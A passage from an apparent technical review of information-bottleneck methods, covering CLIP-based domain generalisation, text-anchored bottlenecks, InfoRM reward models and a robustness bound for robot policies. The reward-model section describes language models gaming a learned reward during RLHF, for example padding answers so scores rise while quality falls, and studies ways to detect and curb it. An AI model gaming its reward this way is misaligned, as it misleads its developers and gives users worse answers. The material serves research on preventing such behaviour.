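- The *entropy bottleneck* penalises H(Z), which equals I(X;Z) for a deterministic encoder with discrete outputs. Since I(Z;D) ≤ I(X;Z), it needs no domain labels. A learned model of the distribution of Z supplies a computable upper bound, much like the reference distribution in VIB.

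Captions affect what the entropy bottleneck discards. Suppose the images are photographs and sketches of two animals, with all four combinations equally common. If captions name only the animal, merging the styles halves I(X;Z) from 1.386 to 0.693 nats and loses no information about the caption. If captions also name the style, an encoder that keeps the style has a lower loss than one that merges the styles, for any λ below 1. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that some captions mention the style, but argue that captions still link domains far better than cropping or recolouring does.

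#### Tests with CLIP

The first experiment imitated the worst-case definition on PACS. The average log-likelihood on the target domain (where 0 is perfect) was −0.8 when the encoder's training included that domain and −4.2 when it didn't.

The second experiment used CLIP, pretrained on 400 million image–caption pairs. Ruan and colleagues froze it, added a few trainable layers and trained those with labels and the CAD bottleneck. They followed DomainBed's procedure but chose the encoder's settings with test-domain validation. Accuracies are in per cent:

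| Network | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no CLIP | 86.7 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 41.3 |
| Small CLIP, frozen | 90.3 | 70.6 | 29.6 | 47.7 |
| Small CLIP, extra layers | 91.2 | 70.6 | 36.4 | 46.8 |
| Small CLIP, extra layers and CAD | 92.0 | 71.9 | 36.2 | 48.8 |
| Large CLIP, frozen | 93.7 | 79.6 | 36.9 | 52.8 |
| Large CLIP, extra layers and CAD | 94.9 | 80.0 | 40.6 | 53.7 |
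| The same, with the target domain in training | 97.2 | 86.3 | 76.5 | 66.7 |

The third and fourth rows differ only in the bottleneck. It added about one point on average, including 1.0 point on VLCS, but nothing on Terra Incognita. Pretraining mattered far more. The small CLIP has the same ResNet-50 design as the ERM network, but without a bottleneck it scored 6.4 points higher on DomainNet and 23.4 points lower on Terra Incognita. Ruan and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training data contained few wildlife-camera pictures, which fits their claim that a representation needs some exposure to the target.

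Another experiment tested the entropy bottleneck on a public set of 400 million image–caption pairs, again training only extra layers on top of the large CLIP. A linear classifier trained on ImageNet then averaged 50.0% accuracy on seven shifted test sets without the bottleneck and 51.3% with it. The bottleneck helped on all seven, but the original CLIP averaged 52.6%, so the bottleneck recovered only half of what the extra training had lost. Training CLIP with a bottleneck from the start might gain more, but this was not tried for lack of computing power.

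### Class names as fixed targets

Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, use only the text half of CLIP to guide training. Their method works with any image network:

1. CLIP's frozen text encoder turns "a photo of a cow" into a vector t of length 1. Each class has one such *anchor*, which never changes.
2. The image network, followed by a small transformer, maps each picture to a vector z in the same space.
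3. The *prediction term* is a cross-entropy loss. The probability of class k is proportional to exp(cos(z,t_k)/τ), where the constant τ controls how confident the predictions are.
4. For each class in the batch, the program averages the picture vectors to get z̄_k. The *alignment term*, −cos(t_k,z̄_k), turns this average towards the anchor.
5. The *compression term*, −‖z̄_k‖, rewards pictures of one class for pointing in the same direction. If two cow pictures have unit vectors 60° apart, their average has length 0.866. It has length 1 only if the vectors coincide.

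The last two terms come from the CEB bound on I(X;Z|Y). Lyou and colleagues replace CEB's learned distribution for each class with a fixed one centred on the text anchor. If the encoder's noise is also fixed, the bound reduces to −‖z̄_k‖cos(t_k,z̄_k) plus a constant. They split this product into two terms with separate weights because training on the product worked poorly. The resulting loss is no longer a bound on I(X;Z|Y), and the network they train adds no noise to z. In practice, the compression term measures how spread out each class is.

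Lyou and colleagues report an average accuracy of about 75% on five DomainBed datasets with ResNet-50, compared with 68.3% for the best earlier methods in the comparison. With a CLIP image network, the average was 86.3%, compared with 79.2%. On NICO++, where backgrounds change, ResNet-50 reached 95.7%, 13.1 points above the next-best method. They validated on the training domains and used the weights of the two terms chosen on PACS for all the datasets.

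Removing terms from the loss gave these accuracies, in per cent:

| Terms in the loss | Office-Home, ResNet-50 | PACS, ResNet-50 | DomainNet, ResNet-50 | DomainNet, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 73.4 | 92.6 | 35.5 | 60.3 |
| Prediction and alignment | 76.0 | 94.2 | 37.3 | 65.9 |
| Prediction and compression | 78.9 | 95.8 | 57.6 | 75.2 |
| All three | 79.0 | 96.9 | 58.3 | 75.8 |

Compression appears to matter most, especially on DomainNet, but that result is puzzling. DomainNet has 345 classes, and the batches had 64 images. If the classes are equally common, about 53 of those images would be the only one of their class in the batch. The average of a single unit vector always has length 1, so the compression term could not affect them. The result is less puzzling if the batch size counts images per environment, but it is still worth checking.

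A second ablation replaced the text anchors with random vectors. On Office-Home, accuracy fell only from 79.0% to 76.6%, still above the best earlier method. On PACS, a simple contrastive loss with fixed random anchors reached 94.8% without language or the compression term, compared with about 85.5% for ERM in DomainBed's own runs. Most of the improvement on PACS therefore probably comes from something other than language or compression, such as the added transformer or the fixed targets. Text mattered more when there were many classes. On DomainNet, random anchors scored 36.4% and text anchors 58.3%.

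Pretraining may also explain some of the gains. Lyou and colleagues repeated the test with DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, and scored 84.9% on four datasets against 81.3% for the next-best method. But those unlabelled images could still have included sketches or paintings. The appendix also needs correcting, because two baselines have exactly the same scores with a RegNet network as with ResNet-50 on all four datasets.

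The method can discard context that a classifier needs. On Office-Home, it was wrong on 7.1% of pictures that a competing method using CLIP's image features got right, including an oven that it labelled a printer. It was right on 13.4% that the competing method got wrong.

### Reward models that face a moving target

Chatbot developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

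The second step, training the language model to raise the reward model's score, creates its own distribution shift. The reward model learned from answers by an early version of the language model, but each update moves the answers towards whatever scores higher. If the preferences in the training data tended to favour longer answers, the language model can learn to pad. The score then keeps rising while the answers get worse, which is called *over-optimisation* or reward hacking.

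Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, put a variational bottleneck inside the reward model. A language model with an extra output layer acts as the encoder for the prompt and an answer, and a small network g turns a random draw of Z into a reward. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the loss is

−ln σ(g(z_w) − g(z_l)) + β[KL(p(z|x_w)‖r) + KL(p(z|x_l)‖r)]

where σ is the logistic function and r is a Gaussian centred on zero. The first part is the usual loss for reward models. The paper describes the second part as a penalty on I(X;Z|Y), but since r does not depend on the label, it is the VIB penalty rather than the CEB one.

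As with a background that predicts the animal, the penalty has no particular reason to remove length if length predicts the training preferences.

#### Effect on over-optimisation

Miao and colleagues ran a simulated test in which a reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human judges. It labelled the training preferences and later scored the results. In one version, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters, and the reward models being tested had between 70 million and 1.4 billion.

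With an ordinary reward model, the simulated judge's score eventually fell while the reward model's own score kept rising. With InfoRM, both scores rose throughout the run. The usual remedy, a KL penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point, helped up to a weight of 0.001, but larger weights reduced performance and none matched InfoRM.

The next test used human preferences and a language model with 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4 comparing the answers. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that InfoRM won and lost, with ties making up the rest:

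| InfoRM against | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 54.5 / 12.0 | 54.2 / 13.3 | 45.1 / 23.5 | 70.4 / 11.6 |
| The same with a KL penalty | 49.0 / 19.5 | 44.3 / 11.4 | 38.5 / 26.3 | 68.6 / 9.8 |
| Ensemble of reward models | 43.1 / 23.8 | 49.3 / 15.9 | 37.3 / 24.9 | 61.4 / 10.5 |
| Reward models with averaged weights | 41.1 / 25.5 | 49.3 / 12.2 | 30.3 / 29.2 | 63.1 / 18.3 |

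InfoRM won more often than it lost in every comparison. However, only the AlpacaFarm prompts came from outside the training distribution. InfoRM's lead over each of the four competitors was smallest on those prompts, and it practically tied with weight averaging. InfoRM's developers ran all these tests themselves, and they note that GPT-4's judgements depend on how its instructions are worded. A judge that shares the reward model's bias towards long answers would also miss over-optimisation for length.

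#### Using the bottleneck to detect drift

Miao and colleagues also found that answers GPT-4 classed as over-optimised tended to lie far from the original model's answers in the space of Z. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure this with the *Mahalanobis distance* d, which takes account of how widely the original answers vary in each direction:

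d² = (z − m)ᵀS⁻¹(z − m)

Here m and S are the mean and covariance of Z over the original model's answers. If Z is Gaussian over those answers, d² has a known distribution, and the method flags any answer whose d² falls in the top 1% of it. With two coordinates, the threshold is 9.21. Developers can use the share of flagged answers as a warning and stop training when it rises.

The 2025 method also penalises the distance while training the language model, so the bottleneck shapes the fine-tuning directly. Miao and colleagues argue that this constrains the model less than the usual KL penalty, which restricts the probability of every token. They report better results than with InfoRM alone, and found the same pattern of outliers across four language models and 15 datasets.

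However, an answer might also lie far from m because it is better than anything the original model could write. If the encoder discards the feature that makes an answer bad, that answer stays close to m and is not flagged.

Miao and colleagues (2024) tested models of up to 7 billion parameters and left much larger ones to future work. A bottleneck also cannot supply information that the human feedback never contained. In *The Alignment Bottleneck*, Cao (2025) models the people who give feedback as a channel of limited capacity and derives a minimum error that more labels alone cannot remove.

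### A bound for robot policies

A *vision-language-action model* takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs a robot's next movement. Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, applies the data-processing inequality to such models, without training a bottleneck. Let X be the clean input and X̃ = X + δ the input after an attack. The model's actions on the two are A and Ã, and A\* is what an expert would do. Tai defines

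capability = I(A\*;A)

robustness = I(A;Ã) − I(A;δ)

The last term is a deduction for policies that copy the perturbation into their actions. The theorem states that

capability + robustness ≤ H(A\*) + I(X;X̃)

The result assumes that the set of actions is finite and that the attack affects the second action, Ã, only through X̃. The proof has three steps. First, I(A\*;A) cannot exceed H(A\*). Second, since A depends on X and Ã on X̃, applying the data-processing inequality twice gives I(A;Ã) ≤ I(X;X̃). Third, I(A;δ) cannot be negative, so subtracting it cannot increase the left-hand side.

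This bound does not establish a trade-off, despite the paper's title, because its right-hand side is the sum of two separate ceilings, and reaching one does not lower the other. In Tai's example, the expert's action equals the input, the policy outputs its input, and the noise is independent of the input. That policy reaches both ceilings at once.

The robustness measure also differs from stability. Suppose inputs are whole numbers, with even and odd equally common, and a robot moves left for even inputs and right for odd ones. An attack that adds 1 to every input reverses every action. But the old action still determines the new one and δ is constant, so robustness takes its maximum value of 0.693 nats. A policy that always moves left is perfectly stable but has zero robustness by this measure.

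#### How far the experiments test it

The main experiments tested OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters, on four sets of simulated tasks called LIBERO. When an attacker could change each pixel by 8 of 255 brightness levels, capability averaged 6.5 nats and robustness 1.3 nats, while the ceiling was about 3,930 nats. A tighter version of the ceiling, which uses the output of the model's frozen image encoder instead of the pixels, is between 86 and 142 nats. Capability is about 2% to 9% of this tighter ceiling.

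Tai reports no violations in 308 checks, 252 of them on synthetic Gaussian data. Because the inequality is proved, only estimation errors could make it appear violated, and with a margin of thousands of nats even large errors would not do so. The estimated ceilings are also less certain than they look, because their formula treats the perturbation as independent Gaussian noise. An attack that brightens every picture equally, without saturating any pixel, destroys no information, so I(X;X̃) would be the full entropy of the pictures.

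On one set of tasks, the success rate fell from 83% to 0% as the permitted change grew from 2 to 16 brightness levels, with six attempts at each strength. Over the same range, measured robustness rose from 1.26 to 1.46 nats, so this measure is a poor guide to whether the robot completes its task. Tai also excludes shifts that change the distribution of inputs, so the theorem does not cover a robot that moves to a new room or gets a different camera.
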